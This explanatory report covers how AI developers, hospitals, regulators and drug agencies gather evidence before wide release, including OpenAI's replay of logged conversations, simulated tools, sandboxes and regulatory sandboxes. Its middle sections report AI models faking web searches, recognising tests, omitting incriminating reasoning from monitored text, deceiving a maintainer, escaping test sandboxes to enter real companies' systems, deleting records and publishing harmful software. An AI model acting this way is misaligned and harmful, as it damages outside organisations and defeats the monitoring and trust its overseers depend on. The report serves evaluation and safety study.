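Replay was fairly good at predicting whether a problem would get better or worse. Across the three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and Challenging Prompts predicted seven. When smaller changes are included, Replay was right on 20 of 27 and Challenging Prompts on 16.

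Replay did less well against the assumption that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, replay came closer in 11 of the 20 categories but was no better overall by the scoring rule that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance. It came closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favors replay, because an assumption of no change is bound to do badly where the change was large, and nobody knows beforehand which categories those will be.

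In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT during the period. They later replayed conversations from an older model, with GPT-5.1 writing the replies, and found the behaviour in their audit even though the older model had not shown it. OpenAI could therefore have caught it before release. But this is one fairly common behaviour, and the forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would do it was about 21 times too low.

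To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect replay would have reproduced the real rates. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the replay system and the live service, such as the software used to generate replies, and less from changes in what users asked. Without the system differences, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

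OpenAI has kept changing the system to make it more realistic. But in its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the method too much in the meantime.

### Coding agents and simulated tools

A coding agent edits files, runs programs and calls other services, and its next step depends on the results. The logs contain only the results of the old model's actions. If OpenAI connected an unreleased model to live systems to get new results, the model might cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

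OpenAI therefore has another AI model simulate the tools' responses. This simulator can consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. Williams and colleagues tested it on recorded coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. They showed an AI judge one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator lacked the extra information, and 49.5 percent of the time when it had all of it, about what guessing would give.

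OpenAI used this method to forecast that GPT-5.6 would more often take actions users would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When its staff began using the model, monitoring showed an increase of similar size. Some of the replayed sessions came from staff using an early version of GPT-5.6, which helped the forecast.

### Does the model know it is a test?

Tests are weaker evidence when a model shows evaluation awareness, meaning it recognises that it is being tested. Replay should make tests harder to recognise because it uses real conversations.

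Replaying recorded conversations produced tests that GPT-5.2 rarely recognized as tests. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1 percent of replayed ones and at least 98.9 percent of those from each group of conventional tests. It seemed to recognize the conventional tests by exam-style questions and other obvious features of their format. The few real conversations it misjudged were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

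OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports less reassuring results. OpenAI used simulated tools to replay 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with both GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra. Astra's written reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of tasks and Sol's in 2.8 percent. The rate was 0.76 percent in the original sessions, which came from several models. Both models had the same tasks, so a difference in tasks can't explain Astra's higher rate.

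This makes Astra's good results harder to interpret. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's. The reduction was about as large when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced suspicion. But a model can be suspicious without writing it down. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, notes that Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than its predecessors, so it may be more aware than its written reasoning shows.

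The monitor also relied on written reasoning to identify misbehaviour. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning, so flags may have fallen partly because Astra left such information out. Awareness of being tested was an even bigger problem in the artificial scenarios used by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Astra voiced this awareness in 41 percent of runs at one high reasoning setting and 51 percent at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

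### Forecasting failures too rare to replay

OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000, although rarer failures could still happen every day in a popular chatbot.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures before any occur. The 3/p rule treats each trial as a pass or a fail, but they also measure how close each passing query came to failing. A model given the same dangerous request 10,000 times might comply only once, and they call that 1-in-10,000 chance the query's elicitation probability. They can estimate it by repeating the query or, for a specific answer, calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to words.

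A larger set of queries will usually contain a riskier worst one. Jones and colleagues found that this risk grows in a regular way. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches, then for large n

−ln Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−b)

where C and b are constants that the developer estimates from the test. In other words, if we write the probability as 1 in 10^k, then k shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

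Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and writes each elicitation probability as 1 in 10^k. One query in 100 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000, so k is 4, and the riskiest has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so k is 3. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies k by three-quarters.

| Number of queries | k | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
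| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 (from the test) |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 (from the test) |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 1 in 178 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 1 in 49 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 1 in 18 (forecast) |

If the developer wants no query to have more than a 1 percent chance of success, it can expect to reach that limit after about 26,000 queries, even if all 1,000 test queries produced refusals. A real forecast uses the ten riskiest test queries instead of two points, but ten is still so few that luck in the choice of queries can affect the forecast a lot.

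Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all their misuse tests of this kind, the forecast was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. It is better for a safety forecast to be too high than too low, but an error of a factor of ten could easily change a decision about release.

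Nobody had checked the forecasts at the scale of a real launch. The largest test sets had about 100,000 AI-written queries, while a popular chatbot may receive billions. The method also assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, which isn't true when attackers learn from each refusal and try something different. For rare failures, Williams and colleagues instead suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and then correcting for the imbalance, as in importance sampling.

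### Shadow mode and silent trials

Replay uses old data, whereas shadow mode runs a new system on live data and hides its output. New driving software, for example, can receive a car's camera images while a person drives, and engineers can compare what it would have done with what the driver did. Suppose the driver brakes for a cyclist and the software would have braked half a second later. The recording shows the disagreement but not whether the car would have hit the cyclist. Everything the cameras record afterwards also follows from the driver's choice. Shadow mode therefore works well for finding situations that engineers should examine, but they can't use it to measure the software's crash rate.

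Predictions that don't control anything are easier to test this way. Hospitals call such tests silent trials. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. From January to June 2024, a model predicted how long each child admitted to the heart services would stay. The hospital kept the predictions for 1,052 admissions hidden from clinicians, then compared them with the actual lengths of stay.

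Hiding the predictions mattered because, as with the sepsis alerts, they might have influenced the results. Staff who expect a child to leave on Friday may plan for Friday and so make the prediction come true. The researchers also calculated monthly results to track the model's performance, but with about 175 admissions a month they could have detected only large changes. If the model was right 70 percent of the time, chance alone could move a monthly figure by seven percentage points in either direction.

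Silent trials can be easier to approve than live ones. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that British hospitals could approve a shadow-mode trial as a service evaluation because it didn't change patients' care. The results then helped staff configure the system and write its safety case. But if the software spots a tumour that the radiologist misses, the patient doesn't benefit until someone reviews the hidden output.

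A silent trial also can't show what doctors would do with the model's output. According to *TRIAGE*, it can reveal that patients differ from those in the training data or that the predicted risks have become inaccurate. Only a trial in which doctors see the output can show whether they make better decisions, ignore the alerts because there are too many, or trust the system when it is wrong. *AI as an intervention* therefore treats silent trials as a way to choose and check a model before an expensive randomised trial. There is little agreement on how to run silent trials. A 2026 survey by Tikhomirov and colleagues, cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals introduce and monitor AI, found that terms and reporting varied widely and that there was no formal guidance.

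### What the logs leave out

Deployment Simulation has a similar limitation, because each replay stops after one reply. A real user would have reacted to that reply, which might have changed the rest of the conversation. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. That finding may hold for misbehaviour that a grader can see in one reply, but replay can't show what a person does next. It could have exposed the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update if a grader had looked for it, but it couldn't have shown whether anyone would quit their job because of it.

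New abilities also attract new uses. If a chatbot can't make purchases, its logs will contain few requests to buy things, so replaying them will reveal little about how a successor that can make purchases would spend people's money. The models in OpenAI's study were close relatives, which may be why changes in users' behaviour caused only modest errors. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden jump in a model's abilities.

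Using the logs raises privacy questions. OpenAI automatically removed account details and other identifying information, and used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats and business customers' conversations, and technical limits forced it to exclude conversations with attached files. These exclusions protect some users but also distort the sample. People may save their most sensitive questions for temporary chats, and a model may make different mistakes when it reads an attached contract than when it answers a question.

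### Testing without the developer's logs

Privacy also gives companies a reason not to share their logs, so outside testers lack the best evidence. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) try WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose creators offered people free access to ChatGPT's models in exchange for permission to publish the transcripts.

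When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations, the average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's recent logs. Despite the data's age, WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less often in about 64 percent of comparisons, where guessing would get 50 percent. About two-thirds of the conversations in Sheahan and Carroll's sample had at most two user messages, and 3 percent contained only a greeting.

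WildChat was much less accurate on the failures most relevant to agents, such as false claims to have finished a task. By one of Sheahan and Carroll's measures, its errors on these were about 37 times larger than on other failures. Outsiders can therefore use public conversations to check a chatbot roughly, but to check an agent they would need newer records of people working with agents. Sheahan and Carroll work on OpenAI's own method, and they could measure WildChat's accuracy only because they had access to the private logs.

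### The first product has no logs

The developer of a first product has no recorded use of an earlier version to replay. OpenAI could forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour because millions of people had already used GPT-5.2. Even WildChat exists only because earlier chatbots were available. Boeing's tests of the 777's engines drew on decades of engine failures, but the company had no similar record for the 787's batteries.

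Shadow mode can help a pioneer if the inputs exist without the product. Cars meet cyclists whether or not software is driving, and patients arrive at a hospital whether or not it uses AI, so a hospital can run a silent trial of its first prediction model. But there were no chatbot conversations to record before the first chatbot existed. A developer could use the closest available records, such as customers' exchanges with human staff, but people may ask a machine for things they would never ask a person.

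Jones and colleagues suggest a small trial with real users as another source of queries. Their method could then extract more information from a few thousand conversations, although early volunteers may use the product differently from the public. Replay therefore eases the circular dependency most for a product's later versions, because someone still has to justify using the first version before there are any logs to replay.

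## What evidence can sandboxes supply?

A developer with no logs to replay can still try a new product in a test sandbox or a regulatory sandbox. A test sandbox protects outsiders by keeping the product away from them, while a regulatory sandbox may let it reach some real customers or patients on terms agreed with a regulator.

### Isolation and realism

AI developers use sandboxes to test whether a model could carry out cyberattacks, since they can't let it attack real companies. In a common exercise called capture the flag, testers hide a piece of information on a target computer and the model tries to break in and retrieve it. Testers usually turn off the safeguards that the public version will have, to find out the most the model can do.

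Isolation makes these exercises less realistic. A human attacker can download tools and look things up, so a model without internet access may seem less dangerous than it is. AISI, the UK's AI testing body, therefore let models use the internet during its security tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how this went wrong in July 2026, during an evaluation of seven models over 122 runs in total.

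In ten of the runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

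Some of AISI's instructions wrongly implied that the exercise had no permitted solution, which may have pushed agents to look elsewhere. But agents sometimes overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits it didn't reconsider that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

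### Sandboxes with an open door

AISI connected its models to the internet on purpose, but other testers did so by accident. The accidents became known after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

Anthropic responded by searching its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in three of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems. In August the company found a fourth incident, dating from January. Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers, had built all the exercises involved, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

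Other developers had used the same testing company. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi, Sultan and Dey) reported in August that a Meta model had entered another company's systems because of the same mistake. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May (*Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, The Straits Times, 2026). Google said the model stopped each time it detected that the companies were real.

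Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but not which systems were off limits. The table summarises the four cases from Anthropic's September assessment.

| Claude model | Its stated view of the outside systems | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Entered an outside system after trying eight times to abandon the task |
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but included in the exercise | Downloaded a company's user data and deleted records |
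| Internal research model | Simulated, until it recognised that they were real | Entered one outside system, then stopped |
| Mythos 5 | Simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real | Published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed |

In July, Anthropic had called the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends). The harsher September assessment concluded that the models had explained away inconvenient evidence and recklessly taken harmful actions to complete their tasks. Anthropic admitted that in July it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

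It also found that the models never tried to hide their actions and had no goals beyond the exercises. The developer was assessing its own products, but METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, agreed to investigate with access to the transcripts and staff.

Anthropic reran parts of the recordings with one detail changed. After finding the real company, Opus 4.7 kept using the company's systems in about 69 percent of reruns, though often only to read them. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut that to 23 percent, and an explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Clearer instructions would probably have prevented that incident. Mythos 5 was harder to stop, and stopped only when researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

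The reruns also suggest that the internal model stopped partly by luck. From the same point in the transcript, it stopped in only about one rerun in twenty, so a developer that had seen only the original run would have trusted the model too much.

### Why earlier tests missed the problem

Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed any sign of misbehaviour this serious. In its July review, six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, had led to an incident. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 4 percent chance of including an incident.

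But the misbehaviour was common under certain conditions. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real, a combination its earlier security tests had never included. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 percent of 150 runs. An automated tester was trying to provoke misbehaviour in these runs, so the rate in a fixed exercise would probably be lower. Still, a fairly small stress test could have exposed the problem if someone had thought to create those conditions.

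Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about a third of their runs. This is hard to interpret because in every harmful run the model had correctly described the situation as at least partly fake. Evaluation awareness may have made the models look more dangerous than they are, because attacking an imaginary company harms no one. Developers usually worry about the opposite, that evaluation awareness makes a model look safer than it is.

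That would be more reassuring if models could reliably tell when a company is imaginary. Mythos 5 described the real internet as a simulation while affecting real systems. Anthropic suggests models may lean towards this conclusion because so much of their training takes place in simulations. How a model behaves when it thinks it is in a simulation therefore matters outside the sandbox too.

### Tests as unplanned deployments

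These tests were unplanned deployments for the organisations whose systems the models entered. Unlike pilots, they had no agreed limits on contact with outsiders, and the models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's public versions. When Anthropic reached two of the affected organisations in July, neither had noticed anything. The January incident went undetected for about seven months.

Testers can justify running an unproven model in a sandbox because the sandbox is supposed to keep it from hurting anyone. They therefore need good evidence that the sandbox is secure before they start testing the model. They have to check its connections themselves, and check again whenever someone changes the setup, because a "no internet access" instruction or a partner's assurance isn't good evidence that the model is contained.

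Monitoring gives some protection if the isolation fails. Anthropic now has monitors that halt a test when a model probes the sandbox's boundary or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and it found they reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers hid the reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent.

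AISI now plans to let models reach only what an exercise needs, and to require a specific reason for any internet access. Testers can also supply a simulated internet, though Anthropic found it hard to make one convincing, partly because its simulated people wrote like AI models. It would make sense for testers to start with full isolation and add real connections one at a time, under live monitoring, when a lack of realism could change the result.

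Even a perfectly sealed and realistic sandbox would leave out the people who will use the system. To learn how they behave, a developer eventually has to run a trial with some of them.

### How a regulatory sandbox works

The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), opened its regulatory sandbox in 2016, and many countries have since copied it. To enter, a firm must show that its product is genuinely new, could benefit consumers and is ready to test. The firm and the FCA then agree how many customers will take part, how long the trial will last and what the firm will measure. A firm without a licence can get a restricted one that covers only the trial. The FCA can also relax some of its own rules, but it can't suspend the law.

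Firms must protect the customers who take part. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) gives the example of firms that used digital currencies to transfer money, which had to promise a full refund if the money went missing. Each firm also needs a plan for closing the trial without harming its customers. After the trial, the firm reports its results to the FCA and can then seek permission for a wider launch, change the product or abandon it.

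A sandbox trial is a pilot deployment under a regulator's supervision, and it has the same statistical limits as other pilots. Suppose 500 customers try a new payment app for six months and none suffers a serious loss. By the 3/p rule, this result rules out only loss rates above about 6 in 1,000. If a million people then used the app for six months, up to about 6,000 serious losses would still be consistent with the trial.

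### What the FCA's scheme achieved

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of the scheme's effects, found that firms raised about 15 percent more capital after entering the sandbox, and that their probability of raising any capital rose by 50 percent. Firms in the sandbox were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

The FCA chose promising applicants for its sandbox, so simply comparing them with all other firms would be misleading. Because the FCA admitted firms in successive groups, Cornelli and colleagues could instead compare firms already in the sandbox with those that entered later. This comparison gives stronger evidence that the sandbox itself helped the firms raise money.

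But funding, survival and patents don't measure safety. A firm can raise money and survive for years while selling a product that harms its customers. To find out whether the sandbox made products safer, researchers would need to compare complaints, losses and enforcement cases between products that went through it and similar products that didn't.

Cornelli and colleagues think the sandbox helped partly because it gave investors more information about the firms. But if investors or customers treat admission itself as a sign of safety, they are relying on a judgement the regulator made before the trial produced any evidence.

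### The European Union's rules

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, either its own or one shared with other countries. The legal definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter VI*, covers development and training as well as testing, "where appropriate in real-world conditions". ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act* adds that a company and the authorities must first agree on a sandbox plan with appropriate safeguards.

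While a company is in the sandbox, the authority can suspend its tests if they create a significant risk that can't be reduced. The company remains liable for any damage it causes, but it avoids fines under the Act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. When the company leaves, the authority writes an exit report, which the company can use as evidence that it complies with the law.

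Article 60 covers tests outside a sandbox for certain high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The company must submit a plan to the authorities and obtain their approval, though in many countries it can assume approval after 30 days without a reply. A test can last six months, and the company may be able to extend it once for another six. Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. Qualified people must oversee the test, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

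These safeguards make a trial less like normal use. A recruiter who checks every ranking can discard a bad one, but the trial then reveals little about what happens once recruiters stop checking. A year is also too short to reveal problems that emerge slowly, such as the drug risks discovered years after approval.

The AI Act exempts research and testing before release, such as ordinary laboratory tests, but not tests in real-world conditions (Article 2(8), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Under a new Article 60a, real-world tests of AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as vehicles, must also comply with those laws.

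In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed several deadlines and allowed the EU's AI Office to set up an additional sandbox at European level. The dates in the table come from Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

| Requirement | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Every member state has an AI sandbox in operation | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
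| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Under the original timetable, a country could have opened its sandbox on the same day that the rules for hiring tools took effect. The new timetable leaves at least four months between the two. If a country waits until the deadline to open its sandbox, a company there still couldn't finish a six-month trial before it had to comply.

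### The AI Airlock

The UK already has a regulatory sandbox for medical AI, called the AI Airlock. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) launched it in 2024 because regulators had designed the existing rules for traditional medical technologies, according to the agency's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*. The Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026) reports that the agency accepted four of 36 applicants for the pilot and seven of 51 for the second phase, which ended in March 2026. The second-phase group included software that writes clinical notes.

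The pilot's tests took place in a virtual or simulated setting, according to *MHRA trials five AI technologies as part of scheme*, so the companies used test sandboxes inside a regulatory sandbox. This protected patients, but the tests couldn't show how doctors would respond to the products during real appointments. Silent trials in hospitals would have the same limitation, although they would use live patient data.

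MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) describes the sandbox's aim as testing how AI devices perform against current regulation and finding where that regulation may need to change. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) presents four case studies, lessons from an independent evaluation, and recommendations for changing the rules and the support developers receive. The agency is also passing its findings to a national commission that will advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare.

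Such work can be useful even if it doesn't produce an accident rate. Before anyone can measure how often note-writing software makes a serious mistake, for example, regulators and developers have to agree on what counts as one. Leaving out a patient's allergy clearly counts and an awkward sentence doesn't, but many errors fall in between. If each developer chose its own definition, hospitals could not compare the results.

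A hospital that wants to buy one of these products still needs other evidence. MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) says that the pilot ran on a compressed schedule and that its reports give only a snapshot of the companies' wider efforts to validate their products. MHRA also says that selection for the scheme is not regulatory approval.

### Selection, capture and secrecy

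The companies in a sandbox are not typical of their industry. The AI Airlock admitted 11 of 87 applicants, or about 13 percent, over its two phases, and companies with weak products may never have applied. If the 11 products had been a random sample and all had proved safe, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that at most about 24 percent of similar products were unsafe. We can't conclude even that, because the sample wasn't random.

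Defenders can reply that regulators choose cases to learn from them, not to estimate an average. A few well-chosen products may be enough to show that a rule doesn't work. Small trials can also reveal common problems. If a fault affects one user in 20, a trial with 100 users has more than a 99 percent chance of including at least one affected user. Many of these faults come from a mismatch between a product and its surroundings, as when the factory robot had trouble with yellow circuit boards.

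Regulators could reduce selection bias by choosing at random among eligible applicants. They could then compare companies that got a place with similar companies that didn't, and measure harm as well as funding. With only a few places in each round, detecting a difference would take many rounds, but regulators in several countries could combine their results if they recorded the same outcomes.

A regulator may also become too sympathetic to the companies it supervises, which economists call regulatory capture. Officials who have spent six months helping a company may find it hard to reject its product, and an agency that promotes its sandbox has a reason to present the results as a success. But a regulator that keeps its distance has to rely on what companies choose to report, which failed badly in the Cruise case. One compromise is to have some officials run the trial and others decide on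 approval. An independent evaluation, like the one in the AI Airlock's pilot, also helps if the evaluator can criticise the agency in public.

Secrecy makes both problems harder to detect. Under the EU's rules, an exit report becomes public only if the company and the authority both agree, so the public may see successes more often than failures. Even one missing result can matter in a small scheme. If four products pass and a fifth fails but goes unreported, the published failure rate is zero instead of 20 percent.

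Companies can fairly object that a firm might not bring an unfinished product to a regulator if every fault became public and competitors could study its design. But regulators could keep designs confidential and still publish the number of participants, the incidents and the reason for ending for every trial they start. Anthropic and AISI released details far more embarrassing than these about their security tests, and other testers can now check for the same mistakes.

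## What happens when release comes first and the evidence is promised for later?

Regulators and buyers sometimes allow wide use of a product at once if the maker promises to supply the missing evidence later, whereas a sandbox keeps a trial small until the results are in. Early release can give people a good product years sooner, but it relies on someone finishing the promised study and on someone acting if the result is bad. Cancer drugs and fighter aircraft show how often this follow-through happens.

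### Trial phases and the early route

Companies normally test a new drug in three phases before they can sell it. In phase 1 they look for a safe dose in a few dozen people. In phase 2 they give the drug to more patients and look for signs that it works. In phase 3 they usually compare it with an existing treatment or a placebo in a larger group. *From Signal to Certainty*, an article about trials for lung disease, reports that the average phase 3 trial involves about 630 patients and takes about 38 months.

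Many people with advanced cancer will not live another 38 months. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore created accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious diseases. To get this approval, a company only has to show that its drug affects a surrogate measure, an early marker such as tumour shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirming trial. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds and can withdraw it if the trial fails.

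A surrogate such as tumour shrinkage saves time because doctors can measure it within months. But the tumour may grow back, or the drug's side effects may cancel out the gain. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) describes the link between surrogates and survival as weak to moderate.

### How many drugs were confirmed?

Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, counted 166 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 1992 to 2022. (One drug can have several, each for a different use.) By August 2024, 102 had become regular approvals, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were still pending. The median time to regular approval was 3.1 years.

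A drug can get regular approval without being shown to help people live longer. Only 34 of the 102 confirming trials showed longer survival. Tibau, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing outcomes emerging after conversion to regular approval for cancer drug indications*, checked whether that evidence came later. Of 77 confirming trials, 25 had shown longer survival when the drug converted to regular approval, seven more did so over a median of five further years, and 45 still had not.

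Some of those 45 drugs may prolong life anyway. Patients in a trial's comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer gets worse, which makes a survival benefit harder to detect. A drug can also improve patients' lives without extending them. A study of 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017 counted improvements in quality of life as well as survival. After more than five years, 43 percent had shown a clinical benefit, according to AACR (2024), the cancer research association that hosted the study's presentation.

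Early access still added many years of life. Naci and colleagues estimate that 178,708 people on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, received cancer drugs early between 2012 and 2020 and gained 76,164 years of life in total. The average gain was about five months each, but three approvals accounted for 68 percent of the total. About 30,000 patients received drugs for uses that later lost their approval. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. That figure was about $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer.

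### Why confirmation comes late

Once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial that might give them the older treatment. The company also has less reason to finish the trial quickly, because it is already earning money from sales that a bad result could end. The times that Tibau, Hwang and colleagues measured fit this explanation.

| Confirming trial | Median years from accelerated to regular approval |
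|---|---|
| Under way at accelerated approval | 2.8 |
| Not yet under way | 5.6 |
| Showed longer survival | 2.2 |
| Did not show longer survival | 3.7 |

Part of the difference between the first two rows is due to a head start. The last two rows suggest that a long wait for confirmation is itself a mild warning about a drug, because the most useful drugs tend to be confirmed soonest.

Most follow-up trials probably finish, but many finish late, and estimates of how many are late vary with the method of counting. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, describes a study of 177 follow-up trials for accelerated approvals from 2012 to 2021, 54 percent of which missed their due date. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* gives a much lower figure for September 2024, with 19 of 113 open studies behind schedule. But it counts a study as on schedule if its start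 date has not yet arrived, which was true of 32 of the 113. RAPS's *Study* reports that companies had completed 76 of 88 trials required or promised after approval, although these were not all for accelerated approvals.

In an extreme case, BioWorld reported in 2023 that the final results for the lymphoma drug Folotyn were due in 2030, more than two decades after its accelerated approval.

### Who acts on a bad result?

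The system sometimes works as intended, though slowly. The FDA gave Zepzelca accelerated approval for a type of lung cancer in 2020. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that the agency withdrew that approval on 30 September 2026 because the trial meant to confirm the drug's benefit had not shown longer survival. The drug kept a separate approval for a different use. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (2026) examines 23 withdrawn US approvals that had relied on trials without a comparison group. Withdrawal took five years on average, and more than ten in one case.

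A company can also contest a withdrawal. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in October 2020, but the approval lasted until April 2023. The health department's inspector general reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and had concerns about three, including Makena's. The FDA had granted all three despite doubts among its own reviewers or outside advisers, according to HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*. BioSpace's *Inspector General Questions FDA’s Accelerated Approval for Biogen, Sarepta Drugs* reports that another of the three drugs, Exondys, was still on sale after eight years without confirmation that it worked.

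Promised safety studies can stall in the same way. In 2021 the FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, although agency experts had objected that the safety data were limited. The FDA required a further study of 300 patients. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that the company had enrolled only 21 by autumn 2025. Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage possibly or probably linked to the drug. Liver damage was one of the risks the study was supposed to measure.

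### The 2022 reform

Congress changed the law in December 2022. Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA* explains that some companies had enrolled no patients in their confirming trials more than a year after approval. The FDA can now require a confirming trial to be under way before approval, and can set enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must report their progress every 180 days, and the FDA must publish the reports. The agency can use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug if the trial fails or the company does not pursue the trial diligently.

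Companies' incentives have changed mainly because the FDA can make them start the trial before they earn anything from the drug. Premier Research's *Accelerated Approval and Confirmatory Trials* describes a case where the agency refused approval because the confirmatory part of the trial had not begun to enrol patients. But the law allows the FDA to require an early start without obliging it to, so much depends on how strict the agency chooses to be.

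It is too early to tell how much the reform has shortened the wait, since a confirming trial typically takes years. The effect may be modest, because 81 of the 102 confirmed approvals already had a trial under way at the time of accelerated approval. An earlier start would have helped only the other 21.

### Fighter jets built before the tests ended

US law has a different safeguard for major weapons. A programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production until it has completed its initial operational tests, according to the National Research Council's *Operational Testing and System Acquisition* (1998). The Pentagon's testing office must then report whether the tests were adequate and whether they confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. In principle, this limits how many faulty weapons the military can buy.

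The F-35 fighter shows how weak that limit can be. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the Pentagon planned to approve full-rate production in October 2019. Testers needed a simulator to judge how the aircraft would perform, but the simulator's development ran years late. According to GAO, full-rate production began in March 2024.

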